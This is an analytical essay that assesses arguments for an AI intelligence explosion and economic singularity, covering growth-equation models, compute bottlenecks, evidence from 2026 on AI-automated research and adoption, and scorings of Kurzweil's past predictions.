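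Each premise assumes that nothing stops capable designers from using their abilities. War, loss of interest or a government ban could stop them.

For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to emulate. He adds that evolution produced intelligence without any foresight, so engineers should be able to do it faster. The second premise relies on the way technology usually develops. Once programmers have a working program or learning algorithm, they can nearly always improve it. (Brain emulation is an exception, since a more exact copy of a brain is not a cleverer brain.)

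The third premise describes the intelligence explosion. Suppose every machine can build a successor that is more intelligent than itself by at least some fixed margin. If the margin is 10 percent and AI++ means a hundred times human intelligence, 49 steps are enough. To support a constant margin, Chalmers assumes that a designer's ability increases in proportion to its intelligence, which he calls the proportionality thesis. He also says this could fail if, for example, a 10 percent gain led to a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The total gain would then be about 21 percent, however many generations followed.

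Chalmers called this thesis the most crucial assumption in the argument and the most promising one to attack. A journal then published 26 commentaries on his paper, and he was mildly disappointed that none concentrated on the thesis. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, he counted about seven wholehearted sceptics among the commentators, only three of whom engaged with his arguments in detail. One of these, the AI researcher Drew McDermott, objected that a series of shrinking gains reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions rule out shrinking gains, because each successor has to be better by a fixed margin. This is correct, but it leaves open whether anyone can build such a successor.

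Even if all three premises are true, growth need not accelerate. If every generation brings the same percentage gain and takes equally long, growth is exponential. Chalmers treats the shortening of generations as a separate idea, a "speed explosion", and expects it to work well with the gains from one generation to the next. His timetable is also much looser than Kurzweil's. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

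### Thorstad's reasons for doubt

The philosopher David Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may come close to human intelligence, but he disputes the growth that is supposed to follow. He thinks that rapid growth sustained over several orders of magnitude is improbable enough to need very strong evidence, and that the leading philosophical defences do not supply it. In the abstract of his 2022 working paper, he called the growth assumptions "scientifically implausible". In his 2024 article, he calls them "undersupported", which criticises the arguments and leaves more room for the conclusion to be true.

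Thorstad's most important reason is that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent, yet crop yields grew 15 percent more slowly. For computing, he cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law continued only because companies put in vastly more people and money. Thorstad thinks AIs doing research would face the same problem, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking for them.

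He also expects bottlenecks. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations as well as designs. It also faces physical limits, since transistors are already about ten times as wide as an atom.

Thorstad's remaining argument is that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would claim that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

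The chess and Go results depend on the scale used. Both games measure players' strength in Elo points, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Elo is logarithmic, so every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten. A program that gains the same number of points every year is improving linearly in Elo but exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, does not mention Thorstad, but the point makes these two examples much weaker evidence for his argument. It doesn't support the other side either, because nobody has shown that odds are the right measure of intelligence. Whether self-improvement accelerates depends on how much faster a better system does the next piece of research, which chess ratings don't measure.

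Thorstad finds that Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with a single case, Alan Turing, whose talent for design led to the computer. An early success in a field is weak evidence about much later improvements. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculates the rate of improvement in AI by dividing the design effort going into it by the difficulty of improving it. He describes several ways this difficulty could be low, such as simplifying an emulated brain so that it runs faster, or training a system on a whole library. Thorstad finds these plausible as first improvements but sees no reason to think that such gains would continue.

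### Two exponents

Thorstad shows that research gets harder. To find out whether this stops acceleration, it has to be compared with the growth in research effort, and economists have an equation for doing so. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995, and several recent papers on self-improving AI start from it. If A is the level of technology and L is the research effort, then

growth rate of A = k × L^λ × A^(−β),

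where k is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1. It allows for the fact that twice as many researchers rarely make twice as much progress, since they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology improves. With a fixed number of researchers, L stays the same while A rises, so the growth rate falls. This is Thorstad's pond with a fixed number of anglers.

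Now let AI do the research. Suppose that A measures how efficiently AI software uses its chips, so that doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. L then rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β).

If λ is larger than β, each improvement raises the growth rate and growth is hyperbolic, whereas a smaller λ means each improvement lowers the rate. The table shows an example of each case, with the borderline case, where λ equals β, between them. The first doubling takes a year in all three.

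| | λ = 1, β = 0.5 | λ = β | λ = 0.5, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 8.5 months | 12 months | 17 months |
| Third doubling | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Fourth doubling | 4.2 months | 12 months | 34 months |
| Thousandfold improvement | 3.3 years | 10 years | 75 years |

Research gets harder in every column, so falling research productivity does not by itself show whether self-improving AI would accelerate. The eighteen-fold drop in semiconductor research productivity even favours acceleration when compared with the industry's progress. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip grew about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014. For growth to have stayed constant while research effort rose eighteen-fold, 18^λ must equal 3,000,000^β, which makes β about a fifth of λ. Each doubling of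 transistors therefore needed about 14 percent more research than the one before. If the number of digital researchers had doubled with each doubling of transistors, research effort would have grown by far more than that.

This calculation favours the futurists too much in one respect, because it assumes that chips alone can supply research effort. Chipmakers also need test equipment and factories, which do not multiply when chips improve. The calculation still shows that Thorstad's best statistic is not enough to support his conclusion without the bottlenecks.

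The model is also less about intelligence than its use in this debate suggests. Because A measures efficiency, Ord calls the result a "labour explosion", in which the number of AI researchers keeps growing but none is more intelligent than the first. He regards this as something of a lower limit, since the AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

Progress can be fast even if it decelerates. With λ at 0.5, a company that suddenly had ten times the research effort would at first progress about three times as fast, even if its growth rate then fell. Ord points to a related danger. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, society would have to absorb a decade of progress each year.

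### Naam's shrinking gains

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam argues that designing minds is probably much harder than accelerating self-improvement would require. He compares it to simulating molecules, where even the fastest approximate methods need four times the computing when the problem doubles in size. If designing intelligence is also an N² problem, a mind twice as intelligent takes four times the work to design. An AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could do twice the work in the same time, so its successor would be only √2 times as intelligent, a gain of about 40 percent. The next gain would be 19 percent and the one after that 9 percent, and intelligence would level off at twice that of the first AI.

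Naam's numbers and the ceiling they imply depend on an unstated assumption that each machine gets the same amount of time and starts the design from scratch. If each machine can build on its predecessor's work, it has to supply only the additional effort. With the team's intelligence set at 1, successive machines reach 2, 3.2, 4.4 and 5.7, and they continue to gain about 1.5 each time. The percentage gains still shrink, so Naam is right that his example produces no take-off, but there is no ceiling. In the growth equation, this is the case λ = 1 and β = 2.

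The essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, objects that Naam holds computing resources fixed, whereas a machine could obtain more hardware to become more intelligent. He also argues that an explosion can matter without going on forever. Even in Naam's version, the last machine is four times as intelligent as the team that began the process. Small advantages can also have large effects. Gwern calculates that a chess program rated 476 Elo points above Magnus Carlsen at his peak would be expected to win about 94 percent of games and 99.8 percent of five-game matches. These are good reasons to take even an explosion that dies out seriously, but they don't show that the gains would speed up.

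Naam's other example is Intel, which uses tens of thousands of people and perhaps millions of processor cores to design better processors. Those processors then help to design the next generation. This loop ran for decades, and the time per doubling stayed roughly constant. The example is a fair warning against assuming that every feedback loop leads to take-off. However, Intel's processors only assisted its engineers, and the number of engineers did not double with each doubling. The acceleration model applies once machines supply the research effort themselves.

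### What a true singularity would require

The growth equation assumes that AI gets better at research continuously. In practice, developers have to design, train and test each new system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and he shows that it matters more than the size of the improvements.

Suppose that every generation takes six months. In ten years there are twenty generations, each of which adds a finite amount, so the total is finite no matter how fast the amounts grow. To reach infinity by a finite date, the process has to meet two conditions:

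- The generation times must shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the philosopher's paradoxes about completing infinitely many steps.
- The improvements, added together, must exceed every limit. Ord calls this the boundlessness condition.

A singularity requires both that capability grow without limit and that the generations take a finite total time. If the nth generation takes 1/n of a year, the total time is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, which grows past any number, so there is no singularity even if each generation multiplies capability by an enormous factor. If the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 of a year instead, the total time is finite, and there is a singularity even if the nth generation adds only 1/n to capability.

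Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model meets both conditions. Computing speed doubles every two years while people do the research. AI then takes over the research, running on the computers it improves. The first doubling after that still takes two years, but the AI then works twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months. The times add up to four years, by which point there have been infinitely many doublings.

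A minimum generation time would keep Solomonoff's process from reaching infinity, and the length of that minimum determines how fast improvement could still be. If no generation can take less than a month, the process settles after about four years at one doubling a month, or roughly a 4,000-fold improvement every year. If the minimum is six months, it settles at fourfold a year, which is slower than the tenfold yearly growth in effective computing that Genewein and colleagues estimate is already under way. Ord thinks a minimum is very likely. A new method of making chips can take decades, and better training methods take months. Developers can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but Ord expects the gains from that to run out if the model itself stays the same.

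He therefore expects any explosion to pass through several phases. Growth begins at the pace of human researchers and speeds up as AI shortens the generations. Once generations can get no shorter, growth continues at a faster exponential rate, and it finally levels off. A hyperbolic model might fit the data well while generations are shortening, but it would predict later growth poorly.

Faster-than-exponential growth does not have to lead to a singularity. If capability grows by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, and the pattern continues, it is still finite at every date. The same is true of Kurzweil's double exponential. Ord found that in 2003 Kurzweil had proposed a mechanism for it, in which A grows at a rate proportional to A × log(A). This would happen if the number of researchers rose with A and each researcher's productivity rose in proportion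 to the logarithm of that number. The mechanism is possible, but it does not account for ideas getting harder to find.

In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) propose a way to tell from measurements which kind of growth is under way. If the speed of improvement rises more than proportionally with the level of capability, they conclude that a runaway is possible. The mathematics is sound as long as this relationship holds at every future level of capability. Ord objects that measurements cover only a finite range, and that slow growth in one range can be offset by faster growth in another, or the reverse. A steep slope is some evidence for an explosion and a shallow one is some evidence against it, but neither is conclusive. He adds that small differences near the borderline can greatly change the outcome, and all measurements of AI capability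 are rough.

On some measures, an infinite value means very little. Ord gives the example of the average time a system works before it makes a mistake, which becomes infinite when the system's accuracy reaches 100 percent. METR's time horizon behaves in a similar way. A model with an infinite horizon would never fail at tasks of the kind METR uses, but it could still be bad at learning from a few examples or having original ideas.

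### Can more researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If an AI company could suddenly run a million digital researchers on the chips it already owns, they might all have to wait for a turn to run experiments. Whether this would happen depends on what economists call the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, the company can largely make up for scarce computing with more thinking, for example by choosing its experiments more carefully. If it is below 1, scarce computing sets a limit on progress.

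If a company's research depends equally on labour and computing, the benefit of multiplying its labour by a thousand while its computing stays fixed depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two. Effective research effort rises about 266-fold with an elasticity of 2, but only 2-fold with an elasticity of 0.5, and in that case even unlimited labour could not raise it further.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what this means for an explosion driven by software alone. If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion requires λ to exceed β, the condition already given. They cite a 2024 study by Ege Erdil and colleagues, who thought this possible but found the evidence mixed. If the elasticity is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to become easier to find as technology improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible,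 because human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI.

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure the elasticity, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that decade computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond by buying a lot more computing per employee, computing and researchers are good substitutes. On this basis they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, well within the range where an explosion is possible.

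But the experiments were also getting bigger. An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers need tests near the scale of the best current models, and these tests took more computing power as the models grew. When Whitfill and Wu measured the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, instead of its raw computing power, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

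Whitfill and Wu have more reliable data for the first estimate. However, they note that if raw computing were the right measure, accounting for the size of the companies' training runs should not have changed the result, and it changed it enormously. The second estimate also has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, although that number is one of the two inputs whose relationship they were trying to measure. The staff figures also include employees who do no research, and some of the wage figures come from job advertisements.

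Better data from the same decade might still not settle the dispute. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI did none of the companies' research before 2025, so they measured how companies balanced chips against people as both increased. An intelligence explosion would multiply the researchers by thousands while the number of chips stayed the same, and no company has been in that position. Forecasters who assume that software can improve explosively on existing chips and critics who assume that a shortage of chips would prevent it are both relying on a number that nobody has measured.

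### AI's contribution to AI research so far

Early gains from using AI in AI research were small. Whitfill and Wu give the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found improvements which cut a language model's training time by 1 percent. At 1 percent per round, halving the training time would take 69 rounds, whereas in Solomonoff's model it halves every round.

AI now does a much larger share of the work of developing AI. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. In September it reported that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. These are the company's own figures, and its own models made the ratings reported in September. Yet Anthropic found no sustained doubling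 in the pace of progress. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that AI was not yet speeding up AI research enough for the feedback to sustain itself.

The large share and the modest effect are compatible. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly, people would still have to do the other 74 percent, and the work as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast. This is Thorstad's bottleneck argument with different numbers. To double the pace, AI would have to take over at least half of the work, measured by the time it takes. The share of code AI writes is a poor measure of this, because programmers may spend most of their time deciding what to build and waiting for results.

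The same arithmetic means that slow progress early on is weak evidence that progress will stay slow. Under the same assumption, research goes ten times as fast when AI does 90 percent of the work and a hundred times as fast at 99 percent. Most of the speed-up comes when AI takes over the last tasks that still need people, if it ever does. Critics are right that the acceleration is missing as of 2026, but both sides should have expected little at this level of automation.

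*Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (Exame, 2026) describes a paper by more than twenty researchers that cites tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Even if that happens, it would show only that AI can supply the research effort. Growth could still slow if ideas get harder to find faster than the effort grows, or if the AI systems doing the research have to wait for chips.

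Ord suggests that AI companies should have to report their generation times, meaning how long each new model takes to produce, and particularly how long the main stages of training take. If AI's share of the work kept rising but new models took as long to produce as before, capability might still grow at an increasing rate, because each model could be a bigger advance on the last. But Solomonoff's model would not apply, because it requires generation times to shrink.

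## From capable machines to a changed economy

The last step in Kurzweil's argument is that society changes about as fast as the technology. Forecasters who rely on this step often treat four events as one: a machine becomes able to do a task, a company sells a product that does it, many people use the product, and the economy then produces more, or different, things. Decades can pass between the first event and the last.

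In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes a similar division, with programming as his example. Language models can write code, companies sell code editors that use the models, and some people make simple apps with those editors. In the final stage, which Narayanan calls adaptation, people change what they do to take advantage of the technology. His example of this stage is extreme personalisation, presumably software made to order for one person. A benchmark score is evidence only that a machine can do the task. Narayanan warns that tests of a model do not show whether a product based on it is useful.

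### An economist's singularity

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who won a Nobel Prize for his work on climate change, pointed out in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) that computer scientists had mostly discussed the singularity without economic analysis. He argued that cheaper computing need not make the whole economy grow faster, because people need food as well as information, and factories also need labour, energy and materials. The outcome again depends on the elasticity of substitution, in this case how easily information can replace these other things.

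In a 2017 revision of the paper, Nordhaus first considered consumers who buy only handicrafts and information, with information getting steadily cheaper. If the elasticity is below 1, they spend a growing share of their money on handicrafts, so the economy's growth falls towards the slow growth rate of handicraft production. American spending on 89 kinds of goods and services from 1929 to 2012 fits this pattern, though the effect slowed growth by only about 0.1 percent a year. A high elasticity among consumers could speed up growth, but it could not produce a singularity.

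That would take easy substitution in production. Nordhaus's model has two inputs, labour L and information capital K, meaning computers and software. The productivity of the capital, A, rises at a constant rate. Then

growth of output = α × (growth of A + growth of K) + (1 − α) × growth of L,

where α is capital's share of income. If the elasticity is below 1, α shrinks towards zero and output ends up growing no faster than the labour force. If it is above 1, α approaches 1 and output becomes proportional to A × K. Because people invest a fixed share of output in new capital, K then grows at a rate proportional to A, and A is itself growing exponentially. The growth rate therefore rises exponentially and without limit. This is the same kind of curve as Kurzweil's "double" exponential, so output is still finite at every date.

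Robin Hanson notes in *Failed Singularity Model* that growth accelerates in Nordhaus's model even though the rate of innovation never changes. An economic singularity would therefore not need an intelligence explosion. In Nordhaus's example with a constant labour force, capital productivity rising by 10 percent a year and an elasticity of 1.25, growth became explosive after about seventy years. By year 80, wages were rising by 200 percent a year, although workers' share of total income was approaching zero.

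### Six tests on American data

Nordhaus's model predicts how ordinary economic statistics should change as a singularity approaches, so economists can check for early warning signs. He counted growth above 20 percent a year as a singularity. In his example, the economy reaches that rate when capital's share of income passes 80 percent.

| What should happen | What Nordhaus found | Result | Implied date |
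|---|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above 1) | An elasticity close to 1 | Ambiguous | – |
| Productivity growth rises | A peak in the 1950s, and about 1% a year in 2000–14 | Failed | – |
| Capital's share of income rises | A rise of nearly 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Passed | 2100, give or take 20 years |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | A slow fall since 1960 | Failed | – |
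| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | A rise, mainly in software and other intellectual property | Passed | More than a century away |
| Productivity speeds up outside the IT industry, revealing gains that the statistics had missed | No broad rise | Failed | – |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity "is not near". The three failures are good evidence that no acceleration had begun by about 2014. The dates are much weaker because he got them by extending recent trends in a straight line, which his own model does not produce.

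In the model, capital's share depends on effective capital per worker, A × K / L. To take capital's share from 40 percent, roughly its level in Nordhaus's data, to 80 percent, this has to rise about 7,800-fold if the elasticity is 1.25, but only 36-fold if it is 2. The date therefore depends mostly on the elasticity, which Nordhaus could not distinguish from 1 in the data. He also saw no reason why it should stay constant. Past data reflect how well spreadsheets and factory robots replaced people, and an AI that could do many more jobs would presumably raise the elasticity.

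Others have drawn looser conclusions from the economic evidence. In a forum discussion, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one commenter thought such economic arguments alone would put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below half, but still left a meaningful chance of an early one. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, reviewed growth theories in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* and found no good economic reason to dismiss transformative AI this century. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu weighed twelve arguments in 2023 and gave even odds of explosive growth by 2100, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). That is close to Nordhaus's own date of 2100, give or take twenty years.

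### The tests in 2026

Economists at Stanford now update a version of Nordhaus's scoreboard every month. The July 2026 edition of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* has twelve indicators, including three of Nordhaus's. It rates two as strong evidence for an economic transformation, four as mild and six as neutral. The lab sees no decisive evidence overall. The growth rates of output and productivity are all rated neutral.

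The lab describes the two indicators rated strong, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, as continuing their historical rise. A trend can earn a strong rating without speeding up, because the lab compares each indicator's latest value with its 2010 level. It uses data up to 2019 to estimate how much each indicator normally fluctuates. An indicator in the top 5 percent of the expected range counts as strong evidence, and one in the next 15 percent as mild. If nothing had changed since 2010, two or three of the twelve indicators should have landed in the top 20 percent by chance. Six did, which is suggestive, although several of them measure related things.

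The lab dropped Nordhaus's test of capital relative to output because it is unclear whether a singularity would raise or lower that ratio. If capital eventually does nearly all the work, each machine will produce more as machines improve, so the ratio should fall. Nordhaus's own model also implies this once output is proportional to A × K (productivity times capital), so a falling ratio was weaker evidence against a singularity than he thought.

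American productivity has grown by 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2019, according to official figures in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). But growth has not accelerated as AI has spread. It was 3.2 percent in 2024 and 2.3 percent in 2025, according to revised figures in Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), and 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

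Workers' share of output has fallen to 53 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The other 47 percent is capital income, as Nordhaus counted it. At the rate of increase he used, capital's share would reach 80 percent in about 2097, almost exactly the date he projected.

### The case for slow diffusion

In a 2025 essay, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread slowly because people, companies and institutions can change only so fast, whatever happens in the laboratories. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but for nearly forty years electricity did little for factory productivity. Owners who just replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came after they redesigned the whole factory around the production line, which also required workers and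 managers to learn new ways of working.

In dangerous or highly regulated work, people also need evidence that a system is reliable, and collecting it takes time. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. They also warn against judging adoption by the number of users. In August 2024 about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

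Some forecasters leave institutions out altogether. Farrell and Shalizi (2026) complain in *AI as Social Technology* that writers on AGI treat it as a universal solvent that will dissolve human institutions and leave only progress. A forecaster who expects hospitals, courts and planning offices to change within a few years needs to explain who will change them.

### AI that does the adopting

A reader of an early draft told Nordhaus that machines already fly and calculate without having made people obsolete, and that businesses take decades to learn to use a new technology. Nordhaus replied that steam and electricity multiplied human work, whereas a singularity would replace human intelligence. Cutting a plane's crew from two pilots to one doubles the output per pilot, but with no pilot, labour no longer limits output. He thought that superintelligent machines would automate tasks faster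 than innovation created new ones for people, though he called this "highly speculative".

The same reasoning applies to adoption. Much of the delay is time spent on work such as converting records, connecting new software to old and retraining staff. A sufficiently capable AI could plan the reorganisation its adoption requires, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around itself. The AI could also take over a job as a new employee does, with no reorganisation. oliviahelens therefore argues correctly in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that AI need not resemble past technologies in the long run just because its effects are gradual at first.

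However, this can shorten only the part of the delay spent on work. Clinical trials and permits would still take as long, and Thorstad expects similar bottlenecks in research. Managers must also trust an AI before they let it reorganise their company, and many slow adopters are slow because they don't yet trust AI.

The reply also requires machines that can do nearly every task. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes conditions under which this leads to runaway growth. At any moment, the tasks that machines do badly limit the value of those they do well. But if using machines generates data that makes them better at all tasks, they can eventually replace labour throughout, and output in the model becomes infinite at a finite date. Neither more data nor more capital achieves this alone. The model shows that bottlenecks need not be permanent, but it does not establish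 how long real ones will last.

### Much more code, slightly more software

If AI can remove the delays itself, it should do so first in software, where products need no factory and rarely a permit. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They combined the public records with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools between 2022 and 2026. They compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who appear not to use AI now use it privately.

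Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools (autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer and agents that work alone) wrote about 17 times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. They saved 180 percent more batches of changes, worked on 50 percent more projects and published 30 percent more releases (finished versions for people to use). Autocomplete by itself had raised releases by 10 percent, and agents working alongside programmers by 20 percent. These rounded figures leave little of the increase in releases to attribute to agents that work alone, although those agents most resemble an AI doing the adopting.

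Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the need for people to review the code and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage. If the two had equal weight in a stage's output, even unlimited code would raise that output by only 26 percent.

They also found that developers had been adding more new apps to the Apple, Google and Chrome stores since mid-2025. But total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in those stores or on SourceForge, another download site. Either the extra apps are poor or people need longer to find them.

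This is the best direct evidence that capability and output can diverge, but it does not come from an experiment. Developers choose when to adopt a tool, and some may do so because they are about to start a large project. The team checked for this by running the same comparison on coding tools without AI. The data also leave out the software that companies write for their own use, where some of the largest gains could be. The 0.25 figure comes from a period when people still did most of the reviewing, so it could rise if AI took over reviewing too.

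### Users and revenue

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they have used AI in any part of their business during the previous two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to figures published by August 2026. This growth is steady but hardly explosive, and a firm where one person consulted a chatbot counts the same as one that hands whole projects to agents. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* cites two surveys of workers that show use at work rising towards 50 percent and one that shows it falling.

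AI companies' revenue is the best evidence for rapid change. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, and press reports put it above $40 billion in August 2026. Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to a source cited by Reuters. Customers are unlikely to pay this much for tools they don't use, so the slow-moving Census figure probably understates how heavily some firms rely on AI.

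Revenue measures what customers spend, though, not what they produce as a result. The two companies' combined revenue, including sales abroad, is also only about a third of 1 percent of the size of the American economy. If it tripled every year, it would reach a tenth of the economy's size in about three years. By then, either revenue growth will have slowed or economists should be able to see in output statistics what customers are getting for their money.

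## How futurists' predictions have been scored

Nobody can score a forecast for 2045 yet, but Kurzweil has also made hundreds of shorter-term predictions whose dates have passed. Most of them come from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which describes life in 2009 and 2019 in detail. People who have checked them report hit rates (the share of judged predictions that came true) from 7 to 94 percent. These scorers mostly agree about what happened but used different scoring rules.

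### From 94 percent to 7

Kurzweil produced the two highest figures himself. In January 2010 a blogger listed seven of his predictions for 2009 that seemed to be wrong. Kurzweil replied that the book contained 108 predictions for that year, of which 89 were entirely correct and 13 "essentially correct". The science journalist John Rennie calculated the combined share as 94.4 percent in *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, a critical article in IEEE Spectrum. That October, in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 in the same book. He rated 115 entirely correct and 12 essentially correct, or 86 percent in total. Of the remaining 20, he rated 17 partially correct and three wrong.

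Stuart Armstrong recruited outside volunteers to judge Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. He divided the predictions into 172 statements and gave each volunteer a randomly ordered list. The volunteers marked each statement true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. Eighteen people offered to help and nine did, making 531 judgements, of which 27 percent were "true" and 15 percent "weakly true". Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) also reports on a second group, who chose which statements to judge and were much harsher. In 2020 he repeated the exercise with 105 predictions for 2019, and 34 volunteers made 3,078 judgements, half of which were "false".

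Luu worked alone and read every prediction strictly as written. He accepted four out of 59.

| Scorer | Predictions | If it came true late | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 for 2009 | Right, if only a few years late | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | Right, if only a few years late | 86% |
| Nine volunteers, 2013 | 172 for 2009 | Right until the end of 2011 | 42% |
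| Second volunteer group, 2013 | 171 for 2009 | Right until the end of 2011 | 30% |
| 34 volunteers, 2020 | 105 for 2019 | Wrong | 24% |
| Luu | 59, mostly for 2019 | Wrong | 7% |

The volunteers' hit rates count predictions rated "weakly true" as hits. If only those rated "true" count, the 2019 panel's hit rate falls to 12 percent, which is not far from Luu's.

### Which predictions, and how many

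The 86 percent and 7 percent figures describe different sets of predictions. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, repeated the 86 percent figure in an article and linked to a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions. Luu scored that list. Kurzweil's figure covers only predictions for 2009, whereas about three-fifths of the Wikipedia list is for 2019 and some of it comes from an earlier book. Luu showed that the list Diamandis linked to does not support the 86 percent figure, but he did not recheck the 147 predictions Kurzweil had scored.

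Even with a fixed text, a scorer has to decide how to divide it into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use by 2009, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's panel judged this as two statements. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, giving Kurzweil half marks even though the only change he predicted did not happen. Splitting can also hurt a forecaster. If three statements depend on a fourth that turns out to be wrong, a scorer who splits them counts four misses instead of one.

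Luu counted a compound prediction as correct only if every part was true. One prediction on the list was that people in 2009 would use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu marked this wrong because only the book-sized ones were in use. Kurzweil rated a very similar prediction essentially correct, partly because an iPod nano was not much larger than a credit card.

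The same rule decides a more important case, Kurzweil's prediction that massively parallel neural networks and genetic algorithms (programs that improve by imitating natural selection) would be in wide use by 2019. Only neural networks were, so Luu counts the prediction as a failure. This is logically correct, but the instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil* told the 2009 panel to think of a prediction as something that allows a person to make a profit. Someone who read the prediction in 1999 and invested in both technologies would have made a lot of money.

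Luu also left several predictions unscored. One was that a $1,000 computer could perform a trillion calculations a second in 2009, which he thought technically true but omitted because he considers peak speed a silly measure of a computer. Adding the three unscored predictions that he thinks a reader might reasonably include would raise his figure to 7 out of 62, or 11 percent. Kurzweil's theory is about calculations per dollar, so leaving out predictions about them removes some of the most direct tests of the theory, even if engineers share Luu's view of peak speed.

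### Three years late, or eight times too high

Kurzweil predicted that a top supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion calculations a second in 2009. That year, IBM was building such a machine for 2012, and Kurzweil called a critic unfair for treating the difference as more than a small delay. By his own account, the new machine would be nearly eight times as fast as the fastest in the world in late 2010, so his figure for 2009 was roughly eight times too high, or more. If a quantity doubles every year, a prediction that comes true three years late was eight times too high for its original date, so a scorer can make the same error sound smaller or larger by describing it as a delay or as a multiple.

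Kurzweil defends his leniency about dates with a scene from his own film. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In the film, a computer fails the test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. Kapor wins the bet, but Kurzweil asks whose view of the future was right, since his critics expect him to be wrong by decades or centuries.

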